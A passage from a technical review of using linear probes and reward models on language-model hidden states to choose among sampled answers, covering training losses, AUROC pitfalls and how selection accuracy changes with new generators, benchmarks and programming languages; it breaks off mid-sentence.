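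The training set may explain part of the weakness. For Qwen3-14B, it held 9,987 answers to 10,000 questions, about one per question, so the probe had almost no examples of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The difference between known and unknown questions was the easiest pattern to learn. Xi and colleagues concluded that their probe was better suited to estimating confidence than to choosing answers, and used it to train models to state their confidence more accurately.

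### How the training loss changes what a probe learns

A developer can instead train the probe on the comparison that selection makes. Li and colleagues tested this in their Q-Probe experiments by training linear probes with three losses, which are the quantities that training tries to make small. Write Q for a candidate's score, r for its true reward (1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise) and σ for the logistic function. The losses are averages, over prompts and candidates, of the following:

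- Squared error: (Q − r)²
- Cross-entropy: −[r log σ(Q) + (1 − r) log(1 − σ(Q))]
- Contrastive loss: −r × exp(Q/β) / (sum of exp(Q/β) over candidates for the same prompt)

The paper's cross-entropy formula omits the leading minus sign that a loss needs. The paper calls the third formula a policy-gradient loss because it comes from a method for directly increasing the expected reward of a selection procedure.

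The fraction in each candidate's contrastive loss is the probability that softmax reweighting returns that candidate. The loss summed over one prompt's candidates is therefore the negative of the probability of returning a correct program. Squared error and cross-entropy treat each candidate separately, so a probe can lower them just by predicting each prompt's pass rate.

The two-prompt example shows how far this can mislead training. Compare the earlier probe, which scores only difficulty, with one that gives every correct candidate 0.6 and every incorrect candidate 0.4, whichever prompt it answers:

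| Measure | Difficulty probe | Ranking probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cross-entropy, with the scores as σ(Q) (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Success of softmax reweighting, with the scores as Q and β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Success of best-of-10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Squared error and cross-entropy both rate the probe that is useless for selection as the better of the two. The contrastive loss ranks them correctly because recognising that a prompt is easy does not lower it. Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator of the loss's fraction by the same factor, so the loss does not change.

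A linear probe could learn both difficulty and ranking. The two conflict when a feature separates easy prompts from hard ones but varies among one prompt's candidates for reasons unrelated to correctness. Answer length could be such a feature, if hard problems usually get long answers but the longer of two answers to one problem is no more likely to be wrong. Squared-error training would then give length a negative weight because it predicts failure across prompts, but that weight would only add noise to the ranking of one prompt's candidates.

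In the MBPP experiment described earlier, the contrastive probe reached a pass rate of 0.46. The cross-entropy probe reached 0.40 and the squared-error probe 0.38, no better than greedy decoding. As Li and colleagues increased N, the squared-error and cross-entropy probes did slightly worse, while the contrastive probe kept improving, though more slowly towards the end. The contrastive probe reached a pass rate of about 0.40 with completions from only 50 training prompts, while the cross-entropy probe needed all 464 to do the same.

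To find out why, Li and colleagues took 200 completions for each training prompt and compared the probe's average score with the generator's pass rate on that prompt. The average score rose more steeply with the pass rate for the squared-error and cross-entropy probes than for the contrastive probe. This supports the explanation that the first two losses lead a probe to devote much of its limited capacity to prompt difficulty. But the result is a correlation and does not show how much of the difference in pass rate this effect causes.

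The spread of the scores may also have contributed. All three probes used β = 0.1, and the contrastive loss includes β, so training with it can spread the scores far enough apart for softmax reweighting to strongly favour the best candidates. Squared error instead pulls every score towards 0 or 1. If a squared-error probe scored a prompt's candidates within a few hundredths of each other, softmax reweighting would choose almost at random even if the ranking were perfect. Within-problem AUROC would separate the two explanations because it depends only on the order of the scores.

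The contrastive loss did not always do best. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the probe trained with it reached 0.45, compared with 0.43 for cross-entropy and 0.36 for squared error. When the probes chose among answers from gpt-3.5-turbo on MBPP, the contrastive loss and cross-entropy tied at 0.69, and squared error reached 0.68. With the same generator on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, cross-entropy did best, at 0.64 against 0.58 for the contrastive loss.

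### A lower AUROC with better selection

A probe trained on comparisons can even look worse on the usual test. If we add 0.3 to all of the example ranking probe's scores for the hard prompt, each correct answer still scores higher than each incorrect answer to the same prompt, so best-of-10 still succeeds every time. But incorrect answers to the hard prompt now score 0.7, while correct answers to the easy prompt score 0.6. The probe ranks all 81 pairs of these answers in the wrong order, and its pooled AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.19.

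Real probes show a milder version of this reversal. In a 2026 preprint, Yudin trained logistic-regression probes on hidden states from eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each layer, the probe used the mean and standard deviation of the activations over the answer, plus the activations at the last token. Yudin compared ordinary classification with RankNet, a pairwise loss that depends only on the difference between the scores of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question:

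pairwise loss = −log σ(Q of the correct answer − Q of the incorrect answer)

Yudin found that a classifier can have a higher cross-validated AUROC than a pairwise probe and still be worse at selecting answers. With four answers per TriviaQA question, the pairwise probe chose correctly 56.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for majority voting. On MATH, the probe beat voting by 2.1 percentage points with two answers per question, but by only 0.6 points with four, a difference that was not statistically significant.

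The probe also picked a correct answer on 91.2% of the TriviaQA questions where at least one of the four was correct. That figure overstates how well the probe chooses, because it includes questions where all four answers were correct. The reported accuracies imply that majority voting would score about 83% on the same measure. The size of the probe's advantage is uncertain, because the TriviaQA results for both methods had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across the three training runs.

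### Choosing among 1,000 answers

The strongest positive evidence at large N comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They asked three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions each, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For every question they sampled 1,000 answers, and a linear probe chose one. The average accuracy over the three models was:

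| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority voting | 22.0% |
| Answer with the highest generator probability | 22.3% |
| Linear probe | 23.7% |
| Perfect selector | 44.3% |

The probe beat greedy decoding and voting for all three models. Its lead over greedy decoding was 3.3 percentage points for Llama-3-8B, 3.2 for Mistral-7B and 1.0 for Gemma-2-9B. The average lead was 2.5 points, which Gekhman and colleagues report as a 12% relative improvement.

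Their training data differ from the usual kind in that each of the 2,000 questions supplied exactly one right and one wrong answer. They kept questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding and used that answer as the positive example. They then sampled 200 more answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, and took one of the wrong ones as the negative example. A score that depended only on the question would do no better than chance on this set, so learning how difficult each question was would not have reduced even the ordinary logistic loss.

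Gekhman and colleagues chose this design because they expected a probe trained on ordinary samples to learn whether the model knows the answer, since correct samples come mostly from questions the model can answer and incorrect ones mostly from questions it can't. They did not test the alternatives, so it is unclear how much the pairing helped. The probe could also have learned to detect improbable answers, because the right answers were the model's preferred ones and the wrong answers came from high-temperature sampling. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the probe chose better than generator probability alone.

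Their measure of ranking is the share of correct-incorrect pairs for one question in which the correct answer scores higher. This is within-problem AUROC, except that ties get no credit instead of half. Ranking well differs from classifying well. For example, when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma-2-9B sometimes answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The probe gave the correct answer, "Volvo", a score of 0.080 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, "BMW Group", 0.065. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would reject both, but best-of-N would return the correct one.

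The probe ranked answers well on average, but its top choice was unreliable. At least one answer was correct for 44.3% of the questions, and the probe chose a correct answer for 23.7%, a little over half of the questions where it could have. When the pool contains many wrong answers, the probe fails if it scores even one of them above every correct answer, as in the three-group model of the previous section.

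In other cases the generator never wrote the right answer. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the pool wherever it was missing, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%, so the probe could recognise some answers that the generator had not produced in 1,000 samples. The study covers only short factual answers to four types of question, from fairly small models, so it does not show that a probe would do as well with this many samples of long programs or proofs.

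Xi and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues both drew questions from EntityQuestions, but only Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out*, found that a probe consistently beat voting. Their paired training data may be one reason. Their probe also used the hidden state after the answer, while the one that Xi and colleagues trained used the state just before it, and the generators and sample sizes differed. The disagreement is smaller than the papers' opposite conclusions suggest, because the probe in *Inside-Out* beat voting by only 1.7 points on average.

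Even when a probe ranks answers to one question well, a classifier that reads only the text may do as well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on language models that run the same layers repeatedly. The probe had an AUROC of 0.740 on 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. A simple text classifier based on word frequencies, which read the same 48 tokens, ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. On a larger set of 237 pairs, the classifier ranked 76% correctly and the probe 71%. With so few pairs, the two methods may be equally good, but developers have reason to compare a probe with a text-only classifier before crediting the probe's success to the hidden states.

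## What happens when the candidates come from a different model?

Developers often change generators, whether by fine-tuning the current one, replacing it with a newer release or sending the same prompts to a cheaper model. The probe then has to rank answers unlike those it learned from. The effect depends on which model's hidden states the probe reads. If it reads the generator's own states, a new generator changes what each number in the input means. If it reads the states of a separate model that processes the text, the numbers keep their meaning, but the answers may differ in style, length and typical mistakes.

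### A probe that reads the generator's own states

Each of a probe's weights applies to one position in a particular model's hidden state. The 812th number in that state has no particular relation to the 812th number in another model's state, because the two models' internal representations come from separate training runs.

A probe trained on one model sometimes can't run on another because its weights don't fit the other model's hidden states. SWIFT reads every layer, so its size depends on the generator, with about 180,000 parameters for Llama-3.2-3B, 270,000 for Llama-3.1-8B and 300,000 for Ministral-8B. Guo and colleagues say developers should train SWIFT separately for each language model. A probe that reads a single layer can fail without an error message. Code-LLaMA-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers at each layer, so software can apply one model's probe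 to the other and return meaningless scores.

Suppose that the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers to a problem differ on average along one direction, by twice the standard deviation of the noise, and that the noise is equally large in every direction. A probe along this direction has a within-problem AUROC of 0.92. If the new generator represents correctness in a direction 30 degrees away, the probe's AUROC falls to 0.89, and at 60 degrees it falls to 0.76. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about 1/64, which puts the AUROC within about 0.01 of chance. A probe moved to an unrelated model will therefore probably do no better than picking at random, but it may lose little accuracy on a lightly fine-tuned version of its original generator.

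Some changes don't harm selection. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every hidden state, it adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking stays the same. But the scores would no longer be calibrated, so a rule such as "reject anything below 0.5" would stop working.

Few studies directly measure how well a probe's old weights still work after the model is fine-tuned. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, compared probes on a coding model at successive stages of training. After reinforcement learning, the hidden states separated correct from incorrect code changes better than before, mostly in the middle and late layers. This comparison shows how much information the states hold at each stage, but a probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still do badly after it.

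Retraining the probe does work. Li and colleagues trained a Q-Probe on a LLaMA-7B model that had already been fine-tuned on human preferences with a method called KTO. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and the probe raised the model's win rate from 51.5% to 55.0%.

A scorer can also use the generator's logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. If two models have the same vocabulary, each position in their lists of logits corresponds to the same token. Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on logits and reached an average of 52.8% on MATH, compared with 57.5% when they trained it on hidden states. They trained a separate scorer for each generator, so it is still unknown whether a logit-based scorer would work on a generator it wasn't trained on.

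### A separate reader model

With a fixed reader, the developer can change the generator without changing the coordinates. The reader then limits what the probe can learn. Li and colleagues tested two readers on answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, with 48 candidates per problem:

| Reader and probe | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No probe, one random sample | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| CodeLlama-70b-Python, linear probes | 0.68–0.69 | 0.57–0.64 |
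| text-embedding-3-small, linear probes | 0.65–0.66 | 0.54 |
| text-embedding-3-small, three-layer probes | 0.67–0.68 | 0.47–0.53 |

The ranges cover the three training losses from the previous section. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, mainly for search. Linear probes trained on these embeddings gained almost nothing. Three-layer probes did a little better on MBPP, the source of the training problems, but on HumanEval, which supplied none of them, they did worse than choosing a sample at random. Li and colleagues suggest that the embedding model is probably smaller than gpt-3.5-turbo, and that training for retrieval may discard information needed to judge code.

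The paper gives two likely reasons why even the CodeLlama reader helped less than in the main experiment, where Code-LLaMA-7B read its own answers. Gpt-3.5-turbo is much stronger on these tasks, which leaves less room for improvement, and another model's hidden states may be less informative about gpt-3.5-turbo's answers than gpt-3.5-turbo's own.

The published figures suggest that room for improvement matters more. On MBPP, a perfect selector would reach 0.80 with gpt-3.5-turbo's candidates, so the probe gained 0.04 of a possible 0.15. Had it gained a little over a third of the possible improvement, as in the main experiment, the gain would have been 0.05, only slightly larger.

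These results test the choice of reader, not the effect of an unfamiliar generator. Q-Probe trains on samples from the model whose answers it will rank, so these probes were trained on answers with gpt-3.5-turbo's style and mistakes.

### How a useful cue can reverse

When a probe with a fixed reader scores answers from a new generator, the main danger is that it relies on a cue that marked mistakes in the old generator's answers but doesn't in the new one's. Suppose the training generator sometimes restarts its calculation halfway through, usually because its reasoning is confused. Restarts appear in 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, so the probe learns to give answers with restarts a low score. Another generator may never restart. A third may restart to check its work, making restarts more common in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

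If half of each generator's answers are correct and the probe relies only on this cue, the results are as follows:

| Generator | Correct answers with a restart | Wrong answers with a restart | Within-problem AUROC | Success of best-of-N at large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 10% | 60% | 0.75 | 69% |
| Never restarts | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Restarts to check | 60% | 20% | 0.30 | 33% |

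At large N, the candidates almost always include some answers without a restart, and best-of-N returns one of those. With the third generator, only a third of such answers are correct, so the probe does worse than picking at random. The probe's weights and reader have not changed, and it still detects restarts well, but this generator's answers are correct more often when they contain a restart.

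Real probes use many cues at once, and some of them will hold for most generators, so a probe can still work on answers from a new source. In their preference experiment, Li and colleagues trained a probe on 40,067 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from three public datasets, then used it to choose among 48 answers from a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, which had not written the training answers. Choosing with the probe raised the share of comparisons won against the dataset's preferred answers from 37.9% to 50.1%, as judged by GPT-4. A perfect selector would have won 91.6%.

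Most of the improvement came with the first five or so samples, but the win rate kept rising slowly after that, so the probe's top choices did not get worse over this range. Li and colleagues did not train a second probe on LLaMA-7B's own answers, so we don't know how much the change in source hurt the probe's performance.

### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

Researchers have run more tests of this kind on larger scorers. In the translation experiment described earlier, LeVine and colleagues found that translating both the source texts and the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 64.4%, only about a point below the result for translated summaries alone. Translated summaries are an imperfect substitute for summaries by a new model, which would make different mistakes as well as use different words.

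LeVine and colleagues found that translating the summaries raised the reward model's expected calibration error from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points, while translating only the source texts lowered it from 14.5 to 10.8.

To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words in the answers at random. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model's scores did not reflect the extra errors. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original answers. If switching to a different generator has the same effect, slightly unfamiliar answers could cause more trouble than very unfamiliar ones. However, LeVine and colleagues warn that random word changes do not represent any real shift.

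The design of the scorer also matters. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compares ordinary, explicit reward models with implicit ones. An implicit reward model is a language model that has been through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. Its score is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer became during that fine-tuning, multiplied by a constant:

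score = β × log(probability after fine-tuning / probability before)

On new examples from the training datasets, explicit and implicit models did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%. The implicit models' accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

Both kinds of model lost far more accuracy than that in absolute terms. An explicit model built on Gemma-2B and trained on UltraFeedback fell from 77.5% accuracy on UltraFeedback to an average of 65.6% on five other datasets. Both the prompts and the answers in those datasets differed from UltraFeedback's. In a separate test that kept UltraFeedback's prompts and replaced only the answers, the implicit model was again less accurate than the explicit one.

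The same paper includes a case in which the scorer causes the generator to change. A generator trained with DPO samples eight answers to each prompt and is then fine-tuned on pairs made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. After each round, the reward model's training data covers the generator's answers less well. With an explicit reward model, the generator's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.6% in the first round and 13.9% in the second. With an implicit one, it rose to 11.0% and then 11.1%. In both cases the gains almost stopped after one round. A response shift would produce this pattern, but the generator could also have reached the limit of what this kind of training can teach it.

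### One scorer, three generators

The SWIFT experiments offer a closer comparison, because Guo and colleagues used the same published reward models to choose among answers from three generators. All three answered the same kind of question, in this case GSM8K school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with 4 candidates and then with 64:

| Scorer | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
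|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random sample) | 53.0 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 54.8 → 43.4 | 80.6 → 73.0 | 84.8 → 86.8 |
| RLHFlow-8B-Deepseek | 52.4 → 60.0 | 80.4 → 80.0 | 88.4 → 93.4 |
| Skywork-Llama3.1-8B | 77.2 → 85.2 | 89.6 → 89.2 | 83.0 → 87.4 |
| SWIFT, trained for each generator | 80.0 → 87.6 | 90.6 → 90.6 | 89.8 → 93.4 |

At N = 64, choosing the answer that Math-Shepherd scored highest was 7 percentage points more accurate than choosing at random when the answers came from Ministral, but 7 points less accurate when they came from Llama-3.1-8B and nearly 10 points less accurate when they came from Llama-3.2-3B. For both Llama models, accuracy also fell as N grew.

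A weaker generator alone does not explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral are almost equally accurate on a single sample. Chance is also an unlikely cause, because an accuracy near 75% on 500 test questions has a standard error of only about 2 points. Unfamiliar problems don't explain it either, because Math-Shepherd was trained and evaluated on both GSM8K and MATH.

Math-Shepherd may have learned from solutions that resembled Ministral's, but Guo and colleagues do not report which model wrote those solutions, so their results can't confirm this. They do report the source for RLHFlow-8B-Deepseek, whose developers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data generated by DeepSeek, another company's language model. This scorer was therefore not trained on solutions from any of the three generators in the table. It still matched SWIFT on Ministral's answers at N = 64, but for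 Llama-3.1-8B it did no better than picking a sample at random. A scorer can therefore succeed with an unfamiliar generator, and it can fail even when it was built from the same model as the generator.

The two Llama models' answers aren't hard to judge in general, either. Skywork's reward model raised accuracy for both on GSM8K. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, Math-Shepherd itself beat a random sample by 11 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 13 for Llama-3.1-8B at N = 64. Its gain there was only 4 points for Ministral, the model with which it had done best on GSM8K. The failure seems to depend on a particular combination of scorer, generator and task. One possible cause is formatting. Math-Shepherd was trained on labels for individual solution steps, so it may be less accurate when a generator lays out its steps in an unusual way on one type of problem.

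Eurus-7B shows the opposite pattern on AQuA-RAT. It improved slightly on random choice with Llama-3.1-8B, but with Ministral its accuracy fell steeply as N grew. The fine-tuned copies of Eurus, each trained on one generator's own answers, did far better:

| Generator | One random sample | Original Eurus-7B, N = 4, 16, 64 | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B, N = 4, 16, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6 | 58.6, 60.6, 56.8 | 68.8, 72.8, 69.8 |
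| Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 48.4, 34.6, 27.2 | 71.2, 71.8, 71.0 |

At N = 64, fine-tuning Eurus added 13 points when the candidates came from Llama-3.1-8B and 44 when they came from Ministral. Some of that gain must come from learning about multiple-choice algebra, which would help with both generators. The much larger gain for Ministral suggests that the original Eurus scored Ministral's answers wrongly because of something specific to them, and that labelled examples from Ministral corrected this. The section "How can the probe's training be corrected?" covers methods for collecting such labels.

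Each SWIFT scorer in the GSM8K table learned from the generator whose answers it scored, so SWIFT's steady results there don't show that a probe transfers between generators. Guo and colleagues did not test whether a small probe trained on one model's answers works on another's. The failures in these tables come from reward models with at least 7 billion parameters. A linear probe on a fixed reader could fail for the same reason, since it also learns whatever cues separate right from wrong in its training answers, but its failures might be larger or smaller.

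### Verifiers that run code

A verifier can also judge an answer by running code instead of reading hidden states. Such a verifier doesn't depend on any model's hidden-state coordinates, so if it is less accurate on answers from a new source, the cause is the answers themselves.

Mohsin and colleagues trained a language model to fix bugs in software repositories and to write a test for each fix, which then accepts or rejects it. The training rewarded tests that caught faulty versions of a fix. Some of these versions came from fixed rules that make small deliberate errors, such as changing a boundary value, and others came from a separate language model. The trained verifier rejected fewer wrong fixes as their source moved away from the training data:

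| Source of the wrong fixes | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Rules used in training | 91% |
| Rules kept out of training | 84% |
| A language model kept out of training | 79% |
| Real failed fixes from independent generators | 74% |

When the verifier's rejection rate for wrong fixes falls from 91% to 74%, the share of wrong fixes it accepts rises from 9% to 26%. The verifier accepted 78% of correct alternative fixes. If it accepts all correct fixes at that rate and 30% of candidates are correct, 79% of accepted fixes would be correct at the higher rejection rate and 56% at the lower one.

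The kind of error changes down the table along with the source of the fixes. A rule that alters one boundary value makes a simple, isolated error, while a real failed fix may come from a misunderstanding of the bug report that is also built into the test. Real failures could therefore be harder to catch even if the training had included them. The same verifier rejected 87% of another collection of real failed fixes from several generators, so results vary widely even among real failures.

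In another experiment, Mohsin and colleagues used the trained verifier with the original, untrained model as the generator. The share of bugs fixed rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. The verifier's benefit was about the same whether the fixes came from the trained or the untrained generator, with an estimated difference of −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 2.4). Both generators began as the same model, so the change of source was mild.

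In *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), checks developed on one company's model often transferred to another company's model. The system prompts a language model to write a few short Python functions that check an answer, for example for a valid format or agreement between its parts. It then revises the functions over 20 rounds, guided by labelled answers from GPT-4.1. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the finished checks, unchanged, to answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They repeated this with five different language models writing the checks.

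They report F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the checks accept. Averaged over the five writers, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Type of task | F1 on GPT-4.1's answers | F1 on Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 57.6 | 58.3 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 54.9 | 52.5 |
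| ComplexFuncBench | Calling software functions | 76.6 | 55.0 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the checks worked about as well on the new generator as on the old. The GPT-4.1 figures come from the answers that guided the search, which should inflate them, so the small differences are more impressive. Results for individual sets of checks changed more than the averages did. On AIME, the set that Gemini 3.1 Flash wrote rose from 51.5 to 91.6, while Claude Haiku 4.5's set fell from 73.1 to 53.3.

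The drop on ComplexFuncBench is hard to interpret because F1 depends on the fraction of answers that are correct. The reported scores are consistent with averaging the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for incorrect answers. GPT-4.1 gets 61.7% of these tasks right, so a set of checks that rejected every answer would score 27.7, and two of the unrevised sets scored exactly that. The same two sets scored 49.7 on Gemini's answers, which is the score for rejecting every answer when only about 1% are correct.

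The finished set from GPT-5.4 also scored 49.7 on Gemini's answers, down from 85.1 on GPT-4.1's. If it rejected every answer, it was right about 99% of the time but useless for selection, because it didn't distinguish the rare correct answers from the wrong ones.

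## What happens when the prompts, tasks or languages change?

The problems given to a probe can also change while the generator and the reader model stay the same. In the translation experiment described earlier, new prompts harmed a reward model less than new answers did. For probes on code, the harm depends largely on whether the probe has to recognise hard problems or rank answers to the same problem.

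### A test with new languages and new benchmarks

Campos and colleagues compared six predictors on two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, then reread the problem with each program and judged whether the program was correct. Its verdict was whichever single-token answer, Yes or No, had the higher probability.

To test the language shift, Campos and colleagues trained predictors on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another. They used 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, and no problem appeared in both training and testing, even in a different language. To test the benchmark shift, they trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, and vice versa.

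They also separated program correctness (whether the program passes its tests) from verdict correctness (whether the model's Yes or No is right). If the model rejects a broken program, the verdict is correct although the program is not. Selection requires predicting program correctness, while predicting verdict correctness helps a developer decide when to run a stronger check. Such checks are often worthwhile because both models judge their own code poorly. Averaged over working and broken programs, their verdicts were right 57% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

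| Predictor | What it uses | Trained on labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | The probability of Yes, or of the verdict given | No |
| EigenScore | How far apart the hidden states of one problem's candidates lie | No |
| Full-state probe | Logistic regression on the whole hidden state | Yes |
| LAT | The main direction separating passing from failing programs for the same problem | Yes |
| Counterfactual simulation | The effect of copying part of the hidden state into other runs | Yes |
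| Value probe | Logistic regression on that same part of the hidden state | Yes |

### A new programming language

The table gives the pooled AUROC for program correctness, averaged over the languages. EigenScore is missing because it scores whole problems rather than single programs.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
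|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Full-state probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

The full-state probe lost 0.088 on Qwen3-Coder and 0.166 on gpt-oss, while output confidence barely changed. The design almost guarantees that stability, because both averages give the same three languages equal weight and confidence has only one fitted parameter, a temperature. Confidence doesn't lose accuracy under shift because it gained almost nothing from training. Still, the probe's lead over confidence shrank to 0.035 on Qwen3-Coder, which was not statistically significant, and to 0.002 on gpt-oss.

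These figures mix candidates from all problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, every method had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 in the new language, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when problems were pooled. If four of ten candidates are correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect candidates are normally distributed with equal spread, a within-problem AUROC of 0.62 means that best-of-10 succeeds 58% of the time, compared with 40% for a random choice. A developer who mistook a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for the within-problem figure would expect best-of-10 to succeed 83% of the time.

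The language change explains this weakness for only one of the two models. On gpt-oss, the trained methods ranked candidates for the same problem fairly well in the training language, with within-problem AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78, but lost most of that ability in a new language. On Qwen3-Coder, the probe was already weak in the training language. In a separate comparison on a matched set of programs, its within-problem AUROC was 0.553 there and 0.540 in a new language.

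For Qwen3-Coder, the probe worked better when it read the hidden state at the last token of the code, taken from the model's own generation without the question about correctness. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.620 in the training language and 0.627 in a new one, so the change of language did not reduce its small advantage over chance.

### A new benchmark

Campos and colleagues conclude that predictors of program correctness transfer between the benchmarks. To judge the cost of a shift, we need to compare two probes on the same test set, because BigCodeBench is harder for every method:

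| Model and test set | Probe trained on the same benchmark | Probe trained on the other benchmark | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.815 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.649 | 0.575 | 0.646 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.723 |

Qwen3-Coder's probe lost only 0.03 when transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, but 0.15 in the other direction. The transferred probe did worse than output confidence in three of the four rows and beat it by 0.008 in the fourth. On Qwen3-Coder, the value probe and counterfactual simulation transferred better from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, reaching 0.815 and 0.813, but this only matched output confidence.

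The ability that transfers is largely that of recognising problems the model tends to fail. To test this, Campos and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On Qwen3-Coder, in the training language, its pooled AUROC was 0.891, slightly above the 0.886 of a probe that had access to the finished program. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.514, and the small difference from 0.5 is probably numerical noise. The prompt-only probe described earlier, from *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, also had a high pooled AUROC on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

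If a probe's scores track problem difficulty on both benchmarks, its pooled AUROC stays high when it is trained on one and tested on the other. But difficulty is the same for all of a problem's candidates, so tracking it doesn't help select among them. The within-problem figures come from the language tests, so the conclusion that a probe transferred between benchmarks helps little with selection is inferred, though well supported.

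The same probe can still help a developer decide which problems need testing or more samples. Campos and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over each problem's candidates to predict whether at least half would pass. Qwen3-Coder's probe had an AUROC of 0.911 in the training language and 0.803 in a new one. EigenScore, which needs no labels or training, reached only 0.528 on the same problems.

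### Why verdict predictors fail on a new benchmark

Predictors of whether a verdict was correct did much worse when the benchmark changed. The score of the probe for gpt-oss fell from 0.829 on LiveCodeBench to 0.478 on BigCodeBench, slightly below chance.

The published pass and acceptance rates suggest a simple explanation. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of gpt-oss's programs pass, but the model accepts only 45% of them. These rates imply that its Yes verdicts are right 89% of the time and its No verdicts only 27%. Predicting that every Yes is right and every No is wrong would therefore work well. On BigCodeBench, Yes is right 59% of the time and No 64%, so the same rule fails. For Qwen3-Coder, the opposite rule works on BigCodeBench, where the model accepts too many broken programs, but not on LiveCodeBench.

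| Model and direction of shift | Rule | Rule's AUROC, before → after | Probe's AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | Trust Yes | 0.81 → 0.47 | 0.83 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | Trust No | 0.61 → 0.48 | 0.64 → 0.52 |

The rates behind the rules come from one of the study's three data splits, while the probe's figures are averages over all three. The close match shows that a probe could get almost all of its accuracy from the model's bias towards one answer, though it doesn't prove that the probes learned these rules. That bias can change with the task. On the LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, "trust Yes" would score between 0.64 and 0.77 for gpt-oss, which may be why a new language did less harm than a new benchmark.

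### Causal localisation

The value probe and counterfactual simulation adapt a method from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). The method is based on the idea that hidden-state features that control a model's answer should stay informative under shift, while features that only accompany correct answers in the training data may not. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and the shifted prompts replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. The paper reports that counterfactual simulation improved average AUROC over five language tasks by 13.84% compared with earlier methods.

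Campos and colleagues apply the idea to verdicts about code in five steps:

1. Take two programs that the model judged correctly, called the base and the source, and run the model on both.
2. At one layer, copy part of the source's hidden state into the base's. This part is a subspace, meaning the state's coordinates along a few chosen directions, six in this case.
3. Let the base run continue through the remaining layers and read its answer.
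4. Adjust the six directions, leaving the model unchanged, until the base run gives the source's verdict. If the two verdicts differed, the copy must flip the answer, and if they agreed, the answer must stay the same.
5. For a new program, compute the six coordinates and give them to a logistic regression. This is the value probe.

With R as the matrix whose columns are the six directions, the copy in the second step is

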